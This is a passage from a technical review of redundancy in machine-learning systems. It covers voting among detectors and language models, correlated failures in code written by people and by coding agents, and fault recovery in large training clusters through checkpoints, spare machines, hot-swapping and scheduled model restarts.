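For each image, the method lists all real objects and all false detections. Cov_OD, the coverage of errors, is the share of this list that at least one detector handled correctly, either by finding a real object or by not reporting a false one. Cer_OD, the certainty of accurate prediction, is the share that every detector handled correctly. Both measures are averages over all images. (This use of "coverage" differs from the probability that a system detects and handles a fault.)

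Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only the first finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Cov_OD is 2/3 because at least one detector finds two of the three objects, and Cer_OD is 1/3 because both find only one. According to Nagao and Machida, the reliability of any voting rule lies between these values. It cannot exceed 2/3 because no rule can recover the dog, and it should not fall below 1/3 because any sensible rule would keep the person.

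The upper limit is optimistic. If the first detector also reports a cyclist who isn't there, the voter receives one vote each for the real bicycle and the false cyclist. The affirmative rule keeps both and the unanimous rule discards both, so neither rule reaches the upper limit. The false report also raises Cov_OD from 2/3 to 3/4, because it adds a fourth entry to the list and the second detector was right about that entry. Mistakes that only one detector makes can therefore improve the score.

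Nagao and Machida tested the measures on 2,000 images per camera from CARLA, a driving simulator. They started with one detector and added four others with different architectures. The table compares the results using mean average precision (mAP), a standard score between 0 and 1 that is higher when detectors find more objects and make fewer false reports.

| Number of detectors | mAP, unanimous | mAP, consensus | mAP, affirmative | Cer_OD | Cov_OD |
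|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.725 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.700 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.493 | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.559 | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.956 |

Each new detector raised Cov_OD and lowered Cer_OD, but the mAP didn't change consistently with either measure. The consensus rule did best with four detectors, perhaps partly because it then requires only two votes out of four, compared with two out of three or three out of five.

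Adding cameras instead of models made the results worse. With one detector and five cameras, Cov_OD rose to 0.903, but the mAP under the affirmative rule fell from 0.522 to 0.387. The spacing between cameras may explain much of this decline, since the nearest extra cameras were 30 centimetres to either side of the central one. For a pedestrian 50 centimetres wide, this shifts the box by 60% of its width at any distance, so the boxes from the two cameras have an IoU of only 0.25. Unless the system corrects for the cameras' positions, it will count the same pedestrian as two objects.

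Nagao and Machida then compared all 21 pairs and 35 trios of seven detectors. Combinations of different architectures had the highest Cov_OD, while similar detectors, such as several from the YOLO family, agreed more often but shared more mistakes. Across the trios, Cov_OD had a correlation of 0.72 with the mAP under the affirmative rule. Cer_OD had a correlation of 0.47 with the mAP under the unanimous rule. They therefore recommend the affirmative or consensus rule for detectors with high Cov_OD and the unanimous rule for those with high Cer_OD.

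They also recommend choosing a third detector that has a low Cer_OD with each of the first two. Their example starts with FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest Cov_OD. Adding RT-DETR, which had the lowest average Cer_OD with them, gave the highest Cov_OD of any trio, 0.947. But YOLOv5n, with the second-lowest average Cer_OD, gave a lower Cov_OD than two of the three remaining candidates. A low Cer_OD may also simply mean that a detector makes many mistakes. The trio with the highest Cov_OD reached a mAP of only 0.557 under its best rule, while RetinaNet alone scored 0.588. Cov_OD can help rule out detectors that are too similar, but it isn't enough to choose a system.

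### A complex model with a simpler checker

The models don't have to be equally capable. A complex model can propose an answer while a simpler one checks only whether that answer is safe. The checker can be simpler because its task is narrower. To prevent a collision, for example, it has to detect that something is in the way, but it doesn't have to distinguish a pedestrian from a parked motorcycle.

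*Perception Simplex* (2022) combines a neural network with a conventional algorithm to avoid collisions. The network detects and classifies objects, while the algorithm looks for obstacles in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The algorithm follows explicit rules, so engineers can work out the conditions under which it will detect an obstacle, which nobody can yet do for the neural network. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the network has missed and a collision is possible, the system takes corrective action. This protects only against missed obstacles, so it doesn't help if the network misreads a speed limit.

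A checker can be useful even if it is much less reliable than the model it checks. If the network misses 1% of obstacles and the checker misses 5%, and their failures are independent, together they miss only 0.05%. As in any one-of-two arrangement, false alarms increase, which here means more needless braking.

deVadoss and Artzt describe a similar arrangement for equally capable models. One model acts as leader and proposes an answer, and the others only validate it. If too few of them approve, another model becomes the leader. This avoids comparing several complete answers, which is useful when two good answers may look quite different. They also cite the Space Shuttle, which ran four synchronised computers that could exclude one that disagreed, with a fifth, independent computer as a backup.

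In a car, the model that checks another often uses a different sensor. A designer can feed the camera, radar and lidar data into one network or give each sensor its own channel with a separate model. One network can combine weak evidence, such as a faint shape in the image and a faint radar echo at the same place. But all the data then passes through the same weights, and there is no second result to compare. Separate channels may each miss the faint object, but a learned mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Two channels can check each other only on tasks that both can perform. Radar can confirm that an object is ahead, but it can't read the number on a speed-limit sign.

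### One larger model instead

Running three models takes roughly three times as much computation as running one, so a designer could use a single larger model instead. Nagao and Machida's results give this alternative some support, because the extra detectors added little to the best single one. RetinaNet alone had a mAP of 0.588, compared with 0.591 for the best pair, 0.593 for the best trio and 0.609 for the four detectors under the consensus rule.

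The two-input digit reader is also less impressive when compared with a better network. The LeNet that Jonckers and colleagues tested classified 98.6% of handwritten digits correctly without withholding any answers. In Nitarach's results for language models, the larger model also did better, although its attempts took more computation.

Other results favour combining models. The detectors YOLOv8n and RT-DETR scored 0.522 and 0.530 separately but 0.581 together, nearly matching RetinaNet's score. Combining them could be worthwhile if the pair needs less computation than RetinaNet, but Nagao and Machida didn't compare how much computation each option needs. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that strong versions with highly correlated failures can be very reliable and still gain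 little from voting.

None of these comparisons uses the same amount of computation for both sides, so they can't settle the question for accuracy. A fair test would also let the single model withhold answers. For example, Wakigami and colleagues could have compared their system with one that reads each digit once and withholds the 3% of answers with the lowest confidence. If that had removed as many mistakes, the second reading would have been unnecessary.

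A second model on another chip with its own sensor can keep working when the first model's chip fails or its camera lens is covered, even if the second model is less accurate. Making the first model larger doesn't protect against either fault, because both occur outside the model.

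## How often do different models fail on the same inputs?

The value of a second model depends on how often it succeeds on inputs where the first one fails. Researchers measure this by giving many programs or models the same inputs and counting how often two or more fail together. Nearly all experiments with hand-written programs, generated programs and question-answering models have found more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent. The size of the excess varies widely, and so does the benefit of voting.

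### Twenty-seven hand-written programs

Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment in a 1986 journal article. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports that 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification without communicating. In the task, called the Launch Interceptor Program, each program had to decide whether to launch a missile by checking a set of radar points against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and combining the results.

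A program entered the experiment only if it passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program. They used each program's failure rate to calculate how many joint failures to expect if the programs failed independently. The product of the success rates is the probability that no program fails on an input, and a sum of similar products gives the probability that exactly one fails. Subtracting both from one gives the probability that at least two fail together. They observed so many more joint failures than expected that they rejected independence. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

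The overlap in failures can differ between projects. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which better training, stable specifications and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of joint failures.

### The same task for coding agents

In June 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code on its own. Five agent systems with 23 language models wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, each from a different combination of system, model and programming language. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They failed together on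 429, which is 29 standard deviations above the expected number.

Most of these joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, while the circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. It affected so few inputs that 200 random tests had only about an 8% chance of exposing it.

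The researchers then took majority votes in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times and accounted for 56% of all failures. Without that program, the average would have been 173 failures per program instead of 387.

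The published figures also show that voting mostly removed failures that only one program had. The figures all fit a pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, two other programs share ten failures, and every remaining failure belongs to one program alone. A group of three then fails on the 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18 programs, as 5,406 groups do. This pattern reproduces both the average of 131 failures and the exact number of groups that never failed. Voting reduced the average by about 256 failures, but only about 26 of those were on the 419 shared inputs, where the average fell from 157 to 131. Almost all of the other 230 or so were failures that only one program had, and most of those belonged to the worst program.

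Voting was therefore very effective against isolated faults but did little against the shared one. Choosing a better agent would have avoided both, since none of the 11 admitted programs written by OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input, but nobody could have known this from the 200 acceptance tests.

### Programs for 224 contest problems

A single specification may be unusually easy to get wrong in one particular way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published in July 2026, covers 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve language models attempted each problem five times for each combination of five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. The researchers had removed problems that were too easy or too hard to tell the programs apart, and they discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. None of the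 twelve models was among the largest available.

To measure the benefit of voting, they defined redundancy effectiveness as the share of the possible gain that a vote achieves:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the measured reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the programs failed independently. Suppose single programs are right on 80% of problems on average, and their vote is right on 86% but would be right on 95% if failures were independent. The effectiveness is then 6/15, or 0.4. A value of 1 means voting works as well as it would with independent failures, and a negative value means voting lowers reliability.

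Overall, the effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. When all the programs came from the same model, it was 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These figures imply that five programs that failed independently would have reached a reliability of roughly 0.95.

The starting value of 0.88 looks high, because a program counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test, and by the study's counts about 68% of the admitted programs did. Averaging over problems rather than programs may explain some of the difference. Votes among programs from the same model were more reliable than mixed votes (0.94 against 0.91 for five programs) because the strongest models contributed most of the admitted programs. These same-model votes had low effectiveness because voting added little to programs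 that were already good.

No combination did better than the best single model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which reached a reliability of 0.98. Votes that combined its programs with those of GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.97.

The researchers also reported that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Their overlap score, which is 0 for independent failures, rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But the score grows with the square root of the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. The larger number of tests alone would raise the score to about 3.0, so most of the increase may not reflect a stronger correlation.

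### Pairs of programs by people and models

Also in July 2026, Almeida and colleagues compared about 19,000 human-written programs with about 40,000 programs generated by 14 language models. People had submitted the human-written programs to a contest website before language models were in common use. All the programs solved one of three small mathematical problems. The study examined one-of-two pairs instead of majority votes. This is more favourable than a vote because it assumes that the system can use the right answer whenever either program produces it.

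The measure was the improvement ratio, the average failure probability of a single program divided by that of a pair. If programs failed independently, each on 1 input in 10,000, the ratio would be 10,000. To compare pools of equal average reliability, Almeida and colleagues removed the least reliable programs from each pool until its average reached a chosen level. The table gives the ratios for two of the problems. In *3n+1*, programs must find the longest number sequence that a simple rule produces from any starting value between two given numbers. In *Factovisors*, they must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another.

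| Pair | *3n+1*, single programs fail on 1 input in 10,000 | *Factovisors*, single programs fail on 1 input in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human-written programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two generated programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A mixed pair did best on both problems. For *Factovisors*, even mixed pairs failed together about 250 times as often as independent programs would. In some pools for *3n+1*, mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, a measured case of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had considered possible.

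The failures on *3n+1* show how this can happen. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of human-written programs failed, but only about 2.5% of programs by commercial language models did. The tests paired every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of these pairs. Many people had probably assumed that the smaller number comes first, but the commercial models' programs rarely relied on that order. Programs by smaller models that run on local hardware also often failed the same 3,725 tests.

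The largest ratios in the study deserve little weight. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, pairing human-written *3n+1* programs with ones written by local models gave a ratio of 2.9 million, 29 times the value expected if failures were independent. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because almost all the pair's reliability comes from the human-written program. They also warn that very reliable pools contain few faulty programs, so a single kind of fault can determine the result.

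### Models that choose the same wrong answer

When models answer questions instead of writing programs, it matters both whether they fail on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answer. Suppose two of five models answer a question correctly. The right answer wins with two votes if the other three models choose different wrong options, but loses if they all choose the same one.

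Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%. Random choices among each question's three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. These percentages do not show how often both models were wrong.

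The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. On Helm, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement was about 13 percentage points higher, while coming from the same company added 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, coming from the same company added 7, and sharing a base architecture added a further 8. This may be because accurate models mainly miss questions with one especially attractive wrong option. It may also be because some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, so accurate models that give the same right answer are marked wrong.

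This result does not necessarily contradict the study of 224 contest problems, in which stronger models had less overlap with other models, because the two studies measured different things. The programming study measured how often models failed the same tests, and the strongest models avoided simple errors that weaker ones shared. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the models chose the same option. Strong models can share few failures and still give the same wrong answer to most of the questions they both miss.

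A model is also worse at checking another model's answers when the two make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade the others. Each grader accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

In the October 2026 benchmark on Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. This agreement helps explain why a vote among 15 models scored only 0.843, while the best model scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

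Shared mistakes may explain only part of the shortfall, because the vote also gave weak models as much influence as strong ones. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 0.746, and the weakest scored 0.577. The vote was still almost ten percentage points more accurate than the average model, and only four models beat it. A vote would therefore help someone who doesn't know which model is best, but not someone who has already tested them all.

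### Model families and committees

If models from the same developer share more mistakes, a designer could reduce the overlap by choosing models from different families. A family is a series of models with similar architecture and training, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. On one set, VQAv2, the correlation between the models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. From the whole correlation matrix, Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the question set.

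| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.3% | 82.9% | 64.3% |
| Plain majority of 17 models | 86.3% | 85.7% | 63.7% |
| Weighted vote of 17 models | 86.7% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
| Weighted vote of the best model from each family | 86.6% | 85.1% | 64.0% |

On two of the three question sets, eight models from different families did practically as well as all 17, with less than half the computation. Voting clearly beat the best single model only on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. Bugaud also tried giving each family a single vote. This corrected 18% to 26% of the answers that the best model got right but the majority got wrong. It also introduced errors on some easy questions, because a weak family now had as much influence as a strong one, and overall accuracy on VQAv2 fell slightly below that of the ordinary weighted vote.

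Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 28 language models that had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, program code, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They estimated the hidden correlation behind the models' votes. Among models that run on local hardware, pairs from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Repeated votes by a single model had a median correlation of 1.00. If models are right 80% of the time and have a hidden correlation of 0.6, a majority vote would be wrong about 14% of the time, even in a very large committee.

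After adjusting for the models' ability and the task, Li and Hai could not distinguish the family effect from zero for bad items. In the Colombian benchmark, models likewise grouped by ability rather than by company, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Part of the family effect in simpler comparisons may therefore arise because related models have similar ability. Even where the effect is clear, as in Bugaud's results, most of the correlation remains between models from different families.

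The correlations also affect how many models in a committee should have to approve an item. Suppose each of five models accepts a faulty program 25% of the time. Requiring all five to approve reduces that rate to about 0.1% if they fail independently, but if they always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 25%, the same as with a single model.

Li and Hai chose how many models had to approve an item by minimising a loss that weighted rejected good items and accepted bad ones differently. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations from half the items and tested the choices on the other half. A simple majority had a loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold using the weights, but assuming independent failures, lowered the loss to 52.5, and including the measured correlations lowered it to 50.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the weights. The correlations mattered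 more for predicting how well a committee would do, where including them more than halved the typical error.

### Why different versions fail together

Shared training data is an obvious cause of shared errors, but developers rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to test this on large language models. Smaller models allow controlled experiments. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same data about California house prices. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlation was above 0.7 among three flexible methods: two based on decision trees and one that adds up a smooth curve for each input. They also trained eight copies of one method, withholding a different input from each, such as the age of the houses. The errors still had moderate to strong correlations because the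 remaining inputs carried much of the same information.

Models trained on the same data don't always make the same mistakes, and the type of model can matter as much as the data. Li and colleagues trained several models on the same small photographs and found that the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other, but only weakly correlated with those of decision trees and simpler networks. The models learned from only 2,000 images and the researchers did not try to make them accurate, so the correlations may differ in practical systems.

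Some language models are also built on others. Kim and colleagues found that a text model and an image-and-text model from Meta's Llama series chose the same answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both missed. Buyers can't always tell when two models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

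Some inputs are hard for any version that takes the usual approach. One problem in the study of 224 contest problems can be solved with a short formula, but many programs counted through the steps one by one and ran out of time on large inputs. Another problem required programs to examine how values were arranged on a grid, but many checked only overall quantities such as the size of the grid, which can be the same for different arrangements. The 34 faulty programs the researchers examined had 16 different patterns of failure, yet most made this same mistake. Voting can still benefit from the different patterns, but the shared mistake makes joint failures likely on inputs outside the tests.

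Ambiguous or faulty tasks also cause joint failures. The Launch Interceptor specification left open which of two methods programs should use to measure an angle. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison allowed for rounding, so their results could differ near the limit. In the Colombian benchmark, several of the hardest questions were about a document the models had not received or a court ruling issued after their training. One had the answer option "thirty percent (10%)". Correcting the question or supplying the missing document might solve such problems, but adding models would not.

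### Which differences reduce the overlap

Using different models reduced the overlap more than changing the language or the prompt did. The table gives the redundancy effectiveness for the 224 contest problems when all the programs in a vote shared one feature.

| Feature in common | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
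| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

When the programs differed in the relevant feature, the effectiveness was 0.44 in every case. So using different prompts added almost nothing, even when one prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

Evidence is mixed on whether using different programming languages reduces shared failures. Among the coding agents' programs, there were 146 pairs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Almeida and colleagues reported that pairing generated C++ and Java programs for *3n+1* gave an improvement ratio of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for pairs drawn from all languages. The C++ and Java ratio is more than twice the value for independent failures, but it comes from a pool with very few faulty programs. For *Factovisors*, human-written C++ and Java pairs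 had a higher ratio than generated ones at the level where both were available. Changing the language can prevent faults that depend on the language, such as numbers too large for a fixed-size variable, but not faults that come from misunderstanding the problem, such as misinterpreting a circle.

A higher temperature makes a model's programs more varied, but it also makes more of them unusable. For *Factovisors*, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the benefit of pairing two generated programs but reduced the number of valid programs from 3,723 to 1,964. It did not change the benefit of pairing a generated program with a human-written one.

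Differences in name, company or language are therefore only a rough guide to which models fail together, and measuring joint failures on a sample of the actual task is more reliable. In the study of 224 problems, the pair of models with the least overlap, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also had the highest effectiveness, 0.59 for three programs and 0.69 for five. Low overlap isn't enough if the models are weak, because too few of the answers in the vote are right.

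## How does a system reconfigure itself after a component fails?

Several versions can outvote a faulty one, but the vote doesn't repair it, and a second failure can leave no majority. A long-running system therefore needs dynamic reconfiguration. It has to detect an error, locate the faulty component, isolate it, switch to a spare or share out the work, restore the data that the replacement needs, and return to normal service.

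*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for replacing failed machines when training on the Aurora supercomputer. Some failures end a run at once, but others let it continue while one machine produces NaN values, which would spread to the weights and the saved copies of the model. Each worker therefore checks its own loss and gradients for NaN. If the system checked only the combined gradients, it would detect the error but couldn't tell which machine caused it, because every worker would have the same NaN. Once the check identifies the machine, the software ends the run, replaces the machine with a reserve, and restarts.

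Any of the six steps can fail. If each one succeeds 99% of the time, provided that the earlier ones did, the whole sequence succeeds only 94% of the time. This probability is the system's coverage, c, and it limits the value of spares. Suppose that a component lasts for a whole mission with probability r = 0.9, and that each spare does the same once it takes over. With unlimited spares, the system completes the mission with probability

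r + r(1 − r)c + r(1 − r)²c² + … = r / (1 − (1 − r)c).

If coverage c is 0.9, the system's reliability is at most 0.989, so it fails at least 1.1% of the time however many spares it has. A system with only one spare but perfect coverage fails 1% of the time.

### Checkpoint and rollback

Large training runs often need to recover from failures, because the workers wait for one another at every step and one failed machine can stop them all. *Sparse Checkpointing for Fast and Reliable MoE Training* (Gandhi and Kozyrakis, 2026) cites reports of failures as often as every 45 minutes at companies including Microsoft and Google, and Meta's projection of one failure every 14 minutes for a job on 131,072 GPUs.

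Training systems usually protect against failures by saving a checkpoint of the weights and optimiser state at regular intervals. After a failure, all workers return to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. This can take many minutes, unlike repeating a single suspicious step.

Saving more often takes more time, but saving less often means losing more work. Suppose that saving takes C minutes, during which training stops, and that the system saves every T minutes. Saving then costs about C/T of the time. A failure occurs on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 minutes of work. With one failure every M minutes, the total loss is about

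C/T + T/(2M).

This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives T = √(2CM). The table applies this formula, usually named after Young and Daly. The last column uses Gandhi and Kozyrakis's more exact expression for the share of time spent on useful training, which here is 1/(1 + C/T) × 1/(1 + T/(2M)).

| Time to save, C | Time between failures, M | Best interval, T | Useful training time |
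|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 45 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 82% |
| 1 minute | 14 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 71% |
| 1 second | 45 minutes | 73 seconds | 97% |
| 1 second | 14 minutes | 41 seconds | 95% |

These figures leave out the time needed to restart, which can waste as much time as the lost work. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for training on about 100,000 GPUs, where a failure occurs every 18 minutes and stops the job for about 10. The system saves every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so the paper estimates that each failure destroys another 16.7 minutes of work. The actual loss would be greater if failures occur at random, because only about 16% of 33-minute intervals would pass without one, and the system would often fail several times before it could save again.

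Mixture-of-experts models are especially hard to checkpoint because they have many more weights for the same amount of computation. In tests on 96 GPUs, Gandhi and Kozyrakis found that an earlier system, which copies checkpoints to the memory of other machines, spent at most 47% of its time on useful work when failures occurred every 10 minutes. Their system, MoEvement, saves the complete data for only some of the experts at each step, so the parts of a checkpoint come from different steps. After a failure, MoEvement loads the first part, repeats a step to bring it up to date with the second, adds the second, and continues until the whole model has reached the same step. It spent at least 94% of its time on useful work even with a failure every 10 minutes.

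MoEvement also limits how many workers must return to an earlier state. Several groups of GPUs each hold some of a large model's layers, and the system records the numbers that pass between groups. A replacement worker can use these records to repeat the lost computations while unaffected groups keep their progress.

*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues) avoids pausing training to save a checkpoint by copying the gradients that workers already exchange over the network. These gradients contain the information needed to produce a checkpoint at every step.

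### Spare machines

Checkpoints preserve a training run's progress, but the run still needs a machine to replace the failed one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a pool of standby machines that the company keeps in a low-power sleep mode, already health-checked and with the necessary software installed. ByteDance sizes the pool at the 99th percentile of the number of machines expected to fail, so it rarely runs out.

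A larger cluster needs proportionally fewer standbys if failures are independent. If each of 1,000 machines has a 0.1% chance of failing before the operator can refill the standby pool, four standbys are enough at least 99% of the time. For 10,000 machines, 18 are enough. ByteDance observed that failures usually affected single machines, but a power fault that disabled 30 machines at once would exhaust either pool, and training would have to wait until more machines were ready.

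In reinforcement learning, some machines can do useful work while serving as backups. One group generates answers with the current model, and another uses these answers to train it. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that replaces a failed training machine with one from the answer-generating group. This requires identical machines in the same data centre, and it doesn't work if the two groups have to take turns.

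The location of spares also matters. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, analyse a Meta cluster with 1,024 racks, each holding 36 trays of two GPUs. A tray fails on average once in 20,000 hours, and repairs take a day. If a rack can run only when all its trays work, about 4.5% of racks are out of service at any moment, although only 0.12% of trays are faulty. Spare trays inside each rack prevent most of these outages.

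| | Spare racks only | Spare racks and eight spare GPUs per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Spare GPUs within each rack | 0% | 11.1% |
| Spare racks | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| GPU time spent on useful work | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Useful output, in GPU equivalents | 59,821 | 61,134 |

The design with spare GPUs in each rack produces 2.2% more than the design with spare racks only, but only because its working GPUs can use the electrical power that the idle ones leave over. Without that extra power, it would produce about 1% less. These figures come from formulas, and a simulation based on the same assumptions agreed to within 1% on the share of useful time.

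The analysis also indicates that faster restarts would shorten recovery the most. Its failure rates imply a failure somewhere in the cluster about every half hour. Recovering from each one takes about nine minutes: two to repeat lost work, one to detect the fault, and six to restart. Saving more often could therefore eliminate at most two of the nine minutes.

PHOENIX reduces the restart time by hot-swapping, or replacing a failed machine without ending the job. Other machines usually hold copies of the failed machine's weights, but its share of the optimiser's data may exist nowhere else. PHOENIX therefore copies that data to another machine's memory at every step, while the GPUs are computing. When a machine stops responding, the others wait while a spare joins, sets up its connections and loads the missing data. The system has to repeat at most the interrupted step.

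Xie and colleagues injected machine failures into training runs on up to 512 GPUs and resumed training in about 40 seconds. Copying the data caused no measurable slowdown. Their method distinguishes transient from permanent faults, so it doesn't replace machines unnecessarily. But the copies in memory don't help if a machine and the neighbour holding its data fail together, so a run still needs occasional checkpoints on permanent storage.

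### Continuing with fewer machines

A training run can also continue without replacing the failed machine. *ReCycle* (Gandhi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this when several workers hold the same part of the model, as they often do. When one fails, the others process its data. If ten workers shared the work equally, each of the remaining nine would have about 11% more to do, although some of the extra work can fit into periods when they would otherwise be idle.

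Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, assign each portion of the training data to several groups of machines in advance. Suppose that four groups have the following portions:

| Group | First portion | Second portion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

Normally each group processes only its first portion, which is enough to cover all four portions. If A fails, D processes portion 1 as well as portion 4. If C also fails, B and D can still cover all four by processing two each. But if A and B fail, portion 2 is lost and the whole run has to restart from a checkpoint.

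One failure doubles the computing time per step because the other groups must wait for D. Later failures add little until more than half the groups are gone, if enough copies remain. With 600 groups and 20 copies of every portion, Lee and colleagues calculate that a run could survive 426 failures on average before it had to restart. It would need about 2.8 times the normal computation, while ordinary replication would always need 20 times the normal computation.

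All of SPARe's performance results come from simulations. Lee and colleagues simulated a cluster of 600,000 GPUs with a failure every five minutes and a one-hour restart. Under these conditions, training with checkpoints alone hardly progressed. SPARe with checkpoints took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as a run without failures, while the best replicated systems took 3.9 to 6.1 times as long.

The simulations assume that SPARe can remove a failed group in a tenth of a second and do not include hot-swapping. If PHOENIX could still replace a machine in 40 seconds at that scale, training would take less than 1.4 times as long as without failures. But PHOENIX's tests used less than a thousandth as many GPUs, and Lee and colleagues expect restarts to slow down as clusters grow. It is therefore unknown which method would work better on such a cluster.

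### Restarting perception models in turn

A failed training machine often stops responding, but a damaged perception model may continue to give plausible answers. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues therefore use rejuvenation, which means restarting models on a schedule whether or not they appear faulty. Rejuvenation can remove a flipped bit or an attacker's changes without first detecting them, because the system reloads the model from a protected copy. It can't correct a learned mistake unless the system loads a different model.

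Their design has three models and restarts one at a time. If a model stops answering altogether, the system restarts that one first. The voting rule depends on how many are running:

- with three models, at least two must agree;
- with two models, both must agree, or the system gives no output;
- with one model, the system uses its answer.

While one model restarts, the other two can detect a disagreement but can't settle it by majority vote. In tests on German traffic signs, the three models failed on an average of 6.3% of images. Given this rate and the measured overlap between their failures, two healthy models would both be wrong on about 2.3% of images, disagree on another 7.9%, and both be right on the remaining 89.7%.

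Wen and colleagues then damaged each model by changing one weight in its first layer to a random value. They chose the random seeds so that the models suffered similar damage, and accuracy fell from 92–96% to 75–77%. They used these figures in a mathematical model to estimate reliability over time, assuming that a machine learning model became compromised after 25 minutes on average, that the system restarted one every five minutes, and that a restart took half a second. Withheld answers do not count as failures, as in Nagao and Machida's definition of reliability.

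| Number of models | Reliability without scheduled restarts | Reliability with scheduled restarts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

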